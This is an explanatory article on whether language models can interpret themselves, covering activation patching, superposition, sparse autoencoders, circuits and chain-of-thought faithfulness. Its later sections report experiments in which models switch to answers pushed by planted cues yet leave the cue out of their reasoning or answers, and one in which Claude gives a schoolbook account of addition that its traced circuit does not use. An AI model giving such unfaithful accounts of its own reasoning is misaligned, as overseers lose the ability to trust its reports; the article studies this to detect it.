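# Can large language models interpret themselves?

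## What would it mean for a language model to interpret itself?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers choose the network's design and training procedure, and training then sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does. Nobody can tell why the model gave a particular answer just by reading the weights. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts watching a model's outputs with interpretability, which aims to learn what the model has picked up in training and what makes it act as it does.

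For a long time, people interpreted neural networks by inspecting them piece by piece, which is slow for a small network and hopeless for a large one. Researchers have therefore proposed that language models do the explaining. A model might report its own reasons, put a network's internal numbers into words, or run experiments as a researcher would. The *target model* is the one whose behaviour or internals need explaining, and the *explainer* is the model that writes the explanation. They may be the same model, two copies of one model, or unrelated models, and much of the disagreement in this field depends on which of these they are.

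### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists, one layer after another. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

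Layers do not overwrite what they receive. Each token has a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling, the arithmetic for one layer is:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads move information between tokens. When the model processes the last word of "Paris is the capital of", a head can fetch information from the position of "Paris". MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one token position at a time, transforming the information already there and often adding stored facts. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split it at any depth into the original input plus the contribution of each component so far, which makes transformers easier to analyze than their size suggests.

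The smallest units inside an MLP are its neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often study *features* instead, which are directions in the space of activations that stand for something, such as city names. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out one task.

### Swapping one activation for another

We can inspect every number in the network, but it is hard to tell which ones affected the output. Activation patching is an experimental way to find out. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an example about capital cities.

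A researcher can give the model the text "Rome is the capital of" and save the activation at one layer over the token "Rome". The researcher then runs the model on "Paris is the capital of", which it would normally continue with "France", but replaces the activation over "Paris" at the same layer with the saved one and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the model continues with "Italy" even though the text still says "Paris", then the saved activation carried the identity of the city, and later layers used it.

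Results are usually less clean than a full switch, so researchers measure how far the output moved. With the score that the model gives to "Italy" in each run, a scale like the one that Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, use for their own patching experiments would be:

effect = (patched run − Paris run) / (Rome run − Paris run)

Zero means the swap had no effect, and one means it fully changed the output to that of the Rome run. The effect also depends on the layer and token where the swap is made. In tests on sentences about linguists and actors, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found that patching works over the subject word in early layers and over the final token in late ones. Swapping "Paris" for "Rome" in a late layer may therefore change nothing, because the information has already moved to a later token.

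Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* against reading too much into a positive result. Patching finds only the parts of the model that deal with the *difference* between the two prompts. Both capital-city prompts call for a country, so patching doesn't reveal what makes the model answer with a country at all. A negative result can also mislead. If two components both carry the city and either one is enough, replacing one leaves "France" in place, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the component is unimportant. Some models even contain backup heads that take over when an experiment disrupts the head that normally does the job. Researchers therefore need separate experiments to test whether a component is necessary for an answer and whether it is sufficient.

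### Explaining a behaviour, explaining a component

Interpreting a language model can mean explaining a behaviour, such as why the model gave a particular answer, or explaining what a part of the network does. An explanation of one may leave the other unexplained.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated a coding mistake by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Given a script with a function randomNum(max, min), the model stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. The model made this error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigators renamed the parameters from max and min to a and b. It had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. This is a good explanation of the behaviour, but it doesn't identify which attention heads or MLPs process the names, and Karvonen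 and colleagues state that they do not offer it as an account of internal computation.

One component a model might describe is a direction in the residual stream that becomes active on the tokens "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris". Li and colleagues give "city names" as a suitable description. From this, a reader learns what activates the direction, but not how the direction affects the model's answer. Patching is one way to investigate that effect.

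### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gave the standard terms for this distinction. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces humans, and *faithful* to the extent that it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. If it is unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. The problem is acute for language models because they learned to write from human text, including human explanations, and so can easily produce fluent reasons. A fluent account of one's own reasoning that is not based on access to that reasoning is a *confabulation*.

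When a model's true reasons are unknown, researchers usually check an explanation's faithfulness with a counterfactual test, in which they change something and see whether the model then behaves as the explanation implies. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader of that explanation will expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If the model answers "no", it is correct about penguins, but its explanation misdescribed how it answers such questions.

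In one real case, GPT-4 answered that BLT sandwiches would be hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The reasoning is coherent and the background facts are correct. But when the researchers asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, GPT-4 answered "no".

Chen and colleagues measured how well a model's explanation lets people predict its answers to other questions. A second language model generates questions related to the explanation, and people infer how the first model would answer each one, using common knowledge only to fill gaps in the explanation. Questions that the explanation doesn't help settle are excluded, and *precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which people's inferences match the model's real answers. Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two-way choices, where guessing would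 get about half. It fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model defend an answer it had rejected, which suggests that the measure is sensitive to bad explanations. But explanations that people rated as more correct and coherent did not help them predict the model any better, so training a model to produce explanations that people like might not make them any truer.

An observer can often guess a model's next answer from the question and the model's first answer, without any explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) therefore proposes comparing an observer's predictions with and without the explanation, and crediting the explanation only with the improvement.

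This test is only a proxy for faithfulness. An explanation that names the wrong cause will pass if that cause and the right one occur together in every question tried. A faithful explanation can also fail, since Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but no human could use them to predict anything. Other tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary across tasks and models. More reliable checks change the network's internals as well as the prompt. For example, if someone claims that a certain activation represents the city, swapping in the activation for Rome should change the answer.

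### Four ways to make a model the explainer

The simplest approach is to ask the model about itself. Binder, Chua and colleagues, in *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, suggest that researchers could ask a model about its beliefs, world models and goals instead of painstakingly analysing its internal workings. Anyone with a chat window can do this without access to the weights. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine a long conversation in which the model works out what the user does not understand and teaches accordingly. They concede that this depends on a cooperative model and is poorly suited to high-stakes checks for deception.

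If a model's answers about itself are unreliable, developers can train it to describe itself. They first run experiments to find out how the model behaves, for instance by deleting a hint from a question and recording whether the answer changes. They then fine-tune the model (train it further) to state the result when asked. Guo and colleagues identify the central worry that the model may learn to imitate plausible explanations without tracking its own behaviour. The training also changes the model, so the explanations it learns describe a slightly earlier version.

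Another approach feeds an activation directly to an explainer, usually one that started as a copy of the target, instead of relying on the model's ordinary answers. Li and colleagues insert the activation at the explainer's input, where a word's vector would normally go, and train the explainer to describe it. Such an explainer is called an *activation verbaliser*. Some write free descriptions, and others, called activation oracles, answer questions about the activation.

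Finally, a model can work as an *interpretability agent*, which proposes a hypothesis about a network, runs experiments with the tools it is given, and revises the hypothesis. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system with separate agents for generating hypotheses, running experiments, verifying the results and deciding what to refine. The agent that runs experiments uses a library of 32 interpretability methods. The network being studied can be unrelated to the model studying it.

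People often call such work autonomous, but how autonomous it is depends on which decisions the model makes alone: what hypothesis to test, which experiment to run, how to revise after a result, and when to stop. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares two set-ups that differ in this respect. In the *one-shot* version, the researchers chose the prompts, ran every available tool and gave the outputs to Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote a description of each component in a single pass. In the agent version, the model investigated each component itself. The descriptions from the two versions may look identical, but only the agent had any say in what evidence to collect.

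Humans usually still choose the topic. Mechanist starts from a topic that a user describes, then forms its own hypotheses. On the six-level scale in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a system that selects and runs experiments within a fixed question is at level 3, and one that also formulates subsidiary questions within a broad domain is at level 4. The scale measures how much humans intervene, and the paper recommends reporting that separately from how well the system performs. An agent could choose every experiment itself and still reach a wrong conclusion. Autonomy is also separate from self-knowledge, since a model can explain itself without running any experiment, as when it answers "why did you say that?"

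### Where the proposal came from

Barez and colleagues trace the wish for machines that explain themselves to MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s with a component for explaining its decisions. MYCIN ran on explicit rules, so it could display the rule it had just applied, but a language model has no such rule to display.

Modern work on using one language model to explain another began at OpenAI in May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations for the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. OpenAI's announcement of the work described a larger aim, which was for models to "form, test, and iterate on fully general hypotheses" as an interpretability researcher would. Asking models about themselves developed in parallel as a separate line of work. Li and colleagues used the phrase "introspective interpretability"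 for training models to describe their own internals. Belinda Li's February 2026 post, *Introspective Interpretability*, drew a lesson for the field from how a simple chat interface had brought language models into the mainstream.

By November 2026, a survey by Barez and colleagues had listed models interpreting themselves as one of six research orientations, defined as using the model under explanation as its own explainer. This definition covers asking a model about itself and training it to describe itself. It usually excludes activation verbalisers because their own training makes them technically separate models, though Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the line is blurry. Agents that study networks belong mostly to another orientation, automated interpretability.

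*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that if models' self-reports became reliable, the main job of interpretability might shift from dissecting mechanisms to building "lie detectors" that check what models report about those mechanisms. It describes the observed abilities as highly limited and dependent on context.

### Three claims that need different evidence

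"Models can interpret models" may mean that a model can explain some network. GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons are evidence for that, as is any agent that works out a circuit in a smaller model, but neither is evidence that a model can explain itself. Self-explanation requires the explainer to be the target, or close enough to it, and how close is a matter of convention. Li and colleagues fine-tune only the explainer and keep the target fixed, so even when the two start out identical, they differ by the end of training. The researchers acknowledge that they use "self-explaining" in a looser sense.

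The most demanding claim is that a model can explain itself better than an equally able outsider could, an advantage researchers call privileged access. Li and colleagues test for it by training several explainers on the same target and checking whether the target's own copy explains the target best. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, defines introspection in a way that requires this advantage. The process must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process that is available to a third party and uses the same amount of computation or less.

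The randomNum mistake shows how easily the claims can be confused. Suppose Gemma, shown its own faulty answer, correctly predicts that renaming max and min would have prevented the error. It has explained itself, and the explanation passes the counterfactual test. But another model could read the same script and answer, notice the suggestive parameter names, and make the same prediction. Unless Gemma predicts more accurately than that model, its success gives no reason to think it used anything beyond the text.

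## Why is the behaviour of a large model so hard to explain?

It is hard to explain a network by working out what each neuron, its smallest part, stands for and then studying how the neurons combine, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that researchers studied closely before large language models existed, one neuron responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*, meaning that it seems to have several unrelated functions. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, although it is the most natural unit of computation in a network.

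### More features than dimensions

The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. On this view, a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the features overlap.

For example, suppose a layer with only two neurons has to store three features, A, B and C. The layer's activation is a pair of numbers, which can be drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet. The layer can give each feature its own arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. A later layer can then measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow. The dot product of two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for an arrow with itself and −0.5 for two arrows 120 degrees apart. If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are therefore 1, −0.5 and −0.5.

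The two negative readings are interference, since B and C are absent and their readings should be zero. Many networks contain a step called a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. After this step, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, so the layer has stored three features in two dimensions without error. Errors appear when more than one feature is present.

| Features present | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
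|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A at 0.8 | 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A and B are both fully present, each reads at half strength. If B is weaker, it vanishes, and the result is the same as for A alone at 0.8. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and leave no signal. Superposition therefore works well only when features rarely occur together. That is plausible for language, where any one sentence involves very few of the features a model represents. Real layers also have thousands of dimensions, which can hold a great many arrows nearly at right angles to each other, so the interference between any two can be far smaller than 0.5.

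The overlap is a serious problem for anyone reading neurons one at a time. If A's arrow points straight up, the neuron for the vertical direction has the value 1 when A is present and −0.5 when either B or C is. A researcher who sees −0.5 cannot tell whether B or C is present. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simpler picture, in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Neuron 1 then fires for both cats and chairs, and studying it alone will not reveal a shared meaning because the two have nothing in common.

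### Separating the features again

If features overlap, one remedy is to train a second network to pull them apart. This is the job of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Methodological disaster zone* describes its guiding assumption, which is that a network stores at least some of its features as directions that may overlap. The SAE converts an activation x into a much longer list h, in which only a few entries are active, and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each entry. In a common version, the arithmetic is:

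h = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·h + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. The first term of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises the use of many entries at once. The columns of D form a kind of dictionary, and researchers hope that each column is one of the model's own features. They then name an entry by looking at the texts that activate it.

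The loss measures accuracy and sparsity, though, not whether the dictionary has found the model's features. In the two-neuron layer, A and B at full strength add up to an arrow of length 1 pointing directly away from C. A dictionary with only the three true features has to use two entries to represent this arrow, which adds 2λ to the loss. An extra entry for "A and B together" would reduce that to λ. Training will favour the dictionary with the extra entry if the pair occurs often enough, even though the layer stores no such combined feature.

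Barez and colleagues list several failures of real SAEs, two of which follow from the pressure to activate few entries at once. *Splitting* happens when a larger dictionary breaks an entry into finer ones, so that "cities" might become "European cities" and "American cities", and no criterion determines which dictionary size is right. *Absorption* is worse for anyone relying on the labels. Suppose one entry stands for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". Since "snake" always begins with S, the SAE can activate one entry instead of two by building that fact into the "snake" entry. The general entry then doesn't activate on "snake", and a researcher who has labelled it "begins with S" will wrongly predict that it does.

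SAEs can also yield different features when researchers retrain them from a different random starting point. The target model is the same each time, so at least some of the differences must come from the SAE. The SAE's reconstruction of an activation also never matches the original exactly. The missing part may include rare but decisive features, not just noise, because leaving them out adds very little to the average error that training minimises.

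### Are neurons readable after all?

Using SAEs makes sense only if individual neurons are unreadable, and in 2026 several groups disputed that premise. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and traced circuits through the neurons directly. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published a much broader challenge, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who had earlier helped to find some of the original evidence for superposition, argues that the field misread it.

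The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were legible too. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds. This counts against superposition, at least in this network, because a network that packs unrelated things together when it runs short of room should have become more jumbled as it shrank. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

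In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into weak activations, and warns against relying on them too heavily. For example, one neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth *recursive generalization* and considers it far less worrying than arbitrary packing, since each step follows sensibly from the one before. That seems right as a point about how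 networks learn, but someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would still fail to predict its response to "do it yourself".

In a technical paper from Goodfire that followed in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these experts on every pass, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a description such as "ships" would do well even if the neuron responded only to the Titanic. In a harder test, they deleted the neuron and substituted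 activations that a model had simulated from the description. Where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The sparsity result came from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. It counted how many neurons each model needs for one token when the rise in loss is held at 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, even though the share of their neurons they need is smaller, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family.

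| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even Goodfire's own model looks less sparse when more of it is counted. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. When that expert is included, inneratom-ai finds that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. These results don't test Cammarata's 90% figure, but inneratom-ai has promised a separate labelling study to do that.

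Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), also from November, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, and Shone and Dunlap translate that vector into words with the Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, so it is less polysemantic than those inputs suggest. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. Across the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

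These results make it hard to maintain that neurons are mostly arbitrary mixtures. They do much less to show that large models are now easy to explain, since even a complete list of legible neurons would not explain how they work together. Cammarata grants that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques apply to those labs' unpublished architectures. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

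### One narrow behaviour, traced by hand

In 2022 Kevin Wang and four colleagues made the best-known attempt to work out how parts combine in a language model. They studied GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and traced how it continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they steer a third group, the "name movers", away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary", into the prediction.

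The full circuit was more complicated than that summary. It contained 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which the researchers sorted into seven groups by role, and one group made the correct answer less likely. They had to support each role with separate patching experiments, then check that the circuit left nothing out and contained nothing superfluous. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that those last two checks involve searching the space of possible circuits. All this work explained how a model with little more than a hundred million weights chooses one word in sentences that follow a template. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits still explain a single token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace.

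Researchers also found backup heads in this circuit. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name instead. This can distort measurements of a head's importance. Suppose a name mover adds 4 points to the score for "Mary", and a backup head adds nothing while the name mover is working. If a researcher deletes the name mover, the backup head adds 3 points and the score drops by only 1. By the usual test, the name mover looks a quarter as important as it was. Barez and colleagues cite this *hydra effect* as one reason why finding a mechanism, and even confirming it by experiment, does not guarantee control over the behaviour. A model's recall of facts is similarly resilient. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

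### Explanations that fit and may still be wrong

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the one the model uses. Consider a rule that answers "yes" when exactly one of two statements is true. One procedure checks that at least one is true and then that they are not both true. Another looks for the first without the second, and then for the second without the first. Both procedures give the same answer in all four possible cases. A researcher can look inside a network for the intermediate steps, but its thousands of neurons may contain signals that match either procedure. This is the problem of *non-identifiability*, where the evidence fits several explanations without singling one out.

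Shi and colleagues applied three strict tests to published circuits. The circuit on its own should perform the task as well as the whole model, the rest of the model should retain nothing relevant to the task once the circuit is removed, and no connection in the circuit should be superfluous. None of the four circuits they tested from trained transformers, including the indirect-object circuit, passed all three. The four were far better than random selections of components, so the original researchers had clearly found something. But in two cases Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. Both the larger and smaller versions fit the behaviour, so we can't tell from the fit alone which connections the model relies on.

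An explanation may also fit only the texts that researchers looked at. They usually label a neuron by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for a common theme. Suppose a neuron responds to numbers followed by units. In a collection of recipes, its top passages would all concern ingredients, and "cooking" would seem a good label. In company accounts, the same method would produce "finance". In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in BERT, an early language model from Google, and called it an "interpretability illusion". A neuron's top sentences could share an obvious theme in one dataset and a different, equally obvious one in another. Shone and Dunlap cite the finding as one reason researchers gave up on neurons.

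Illusions can also make a neuron's behaviour look less coherent than it is. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the labelling tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

Such mistakes are harder to catch because there is no known correct answer to check against. A programmer can test an image classifier on photographs that people have labelled, but nobody has the correct explanation of a large language model. Shi and colleagues partly got around this problem by including two circuits that researchers had hard-coded into a model, whose correct explanation was therefore known. Those circuits behaved as ideal circuits should, which is good evidence that the tests work. But when a circuit from a trained model fails, the tests cannot show whether the researchers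 found the wrong circuit or the model has no compact circuit for that task.

The lack of an answer key also affects automated methods. Developers have scored circuit-finding algorithms by how well they recover the circuits that humans found, including those that fell short in these tests. An algorithm could therefore score lower for finding a better circuit than the human one. The right explanation may also not be in human terms. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts that people have no words for, and say that interpretability research has hardly explored such concepts.

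### Full understanding or useful answers

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these difficulties. Some take the *ambitious* approach of trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, an aim Leo Gao of OpenAI defended in 2025. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued the same year for a *pragmatic* alternative, in which researchers choose tasks where they can measure success and use whatever method works best, whether or not it reveals the mechanism.

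In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A pragmatist would use the classifier. A more ambitious researcher would reply that a classifier gives little reason to expect success on harms unlike its training examples, whereas understanding the mechanism might. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A test of the model's answers could easily miss this, which is a reason to look inside the model.

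Anthropic's interpretability team, long committed to full decomposition, has moved towards a more pragmatic approach. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Another is that models have misbehaved in ways that call for investigation, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

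Both camps need far more labour than human experts can supply. By inneratom-ai's count, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token. Studying each for one minute would take a person more than two years of full-time work, and they would still not know how the neurons interact. The pragmatic camp has less to explain, but it faces new questions with each new model and incident. Both camps have already begun to delegate work to AI agents. Tigges and colleagues had agents experiment on neurons and write the descriptions, and Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to help pick the neurons for their safety tests.

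## Are models right about their own reasons when simply asked?

The easiest way to find out why a model gave an answer is to ask it. Developers also train many models, called *reasoning models*, to write out their working before they answer. This text, the *chain of thought*, looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Anthropic has asked whether Claude's written steps are the ones it took, or whether it sometimes makes up a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached. To check, researchers need to know the true reason, which they can arrange by planting one themselves.

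### Planting a reason

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with C. A researcher asks the question again, but adds a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. If the model now answers A, the added sentence probably caused the switch, since nothing else in the prompt changed. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought gives the professor any credit. Over many questions, this yields a rate:

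acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the cue / all switches to the cued answer

Questions on which the model keeps its first answer don't count, because the cue had no visible effect there.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. They found that models followed cues such as an expert's suggested answer, but justified the answer on other grounds in their written reasoning, without mentioning the cue. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the method to reasoning models, using six kinds of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it switched to the cued answer, and the open Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

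In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. For each question, Young picked one wrong option at random and used six cues to push the model towards it. One cue was the professor. Three others told the model that it had chosen this option in an earlier conversation, that the automated grader expected it, or that someone had obtained it through unauthorised access. Another put the option in a fake answer key. The last moved the option to first place, and it changed so few answers that Young left it out of the comparison between cues.

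Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue or just mentioned it. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other models then voted on the cases with no match.

| Model | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search first | Difference in points |
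|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | +9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | +18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | +30.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | +12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | +6.5 |
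| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | +23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |

Size explains little of this. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have the same number of parameters, yet they are almost 25 points apart by Claude's judgement.

How often models acknowledged a cue also depended on its kind. They acknowledged social pressure least often, although Young had expected them to mention subtle cues, such as the fake answer key, less often than overt ones. By Claude's judgement, they acknowledged the supposed earlier answer in 35.5% of switches, the professor in 53.9% and the unauthorised access in 79.4%. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's reasoning may therefore mention whatever seems notable, whether or not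 it determined the answer.

### How much depends on the counting

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 39% in Anthropic's experiment and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the rates differ because the newer cues were more explicit, the model may have been updated between the experiments, and the new judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A model's rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was tested.

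The choice of measure can even change what kind of failure we seem to see. For the professor cue, the phrase search gives 97.3% and Claude's judgement gives 53.9%. The models almost always mentioned the professor, but in many of those cases, as Claude read them, they then presented the answer as one they had worked out independently. That explanation is more misleading than one that omits the professor, and a keyword search will miss it. However, Claude judged only the text, and nobody checked its judgements against the models' internals.

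Some switches may also have nothing to do with the cue. A model that is unsure of an answer can change it after any small change to the prompt, and some of those changes will land on the cued option by chance. This matters most for the weakest cues. When the cue was a supposed earlier answer, models switched to it in only 650 of 5,976 runs. If 3% of the runs would have switched to that option anyway, about 180 of the 650 switches happened by chance, and the reasoning in those runs was accurate in not giving the cue as a reason. The acknowledgement rate among the rest would then be about 49% instead of 35.5%. Researchers can estimate the number of chance switches by counting how often answers change to options that no cue suggested.

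Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 switches and found that 55.4% mentioned the cue in the reasoning but not in the answer, 32.4% mentioned it in both, and 11.8% in neither. In an extreme case, Young found that GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the cue in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. However, the prompts told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask for reasons, so some answers may have omitted the cue just to be brief.

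These experiments also cover only the causes that researchers thought to plant, in models that nobody had trained to report them. Finding an unplanted cause, like the parameter names that misled Gemma in the randomNum example, requires further edits to the prompt. Nobody asked the models why they chose A, so the results don't show what they would have answered.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59, then asked the model how it got its answer. The circuit has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works out only the last digit, much as a person recalls a times table. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number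 ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method children learn at school. Its account of adding the last digits loosely matches the second path, but the circuit contains no carrying step.

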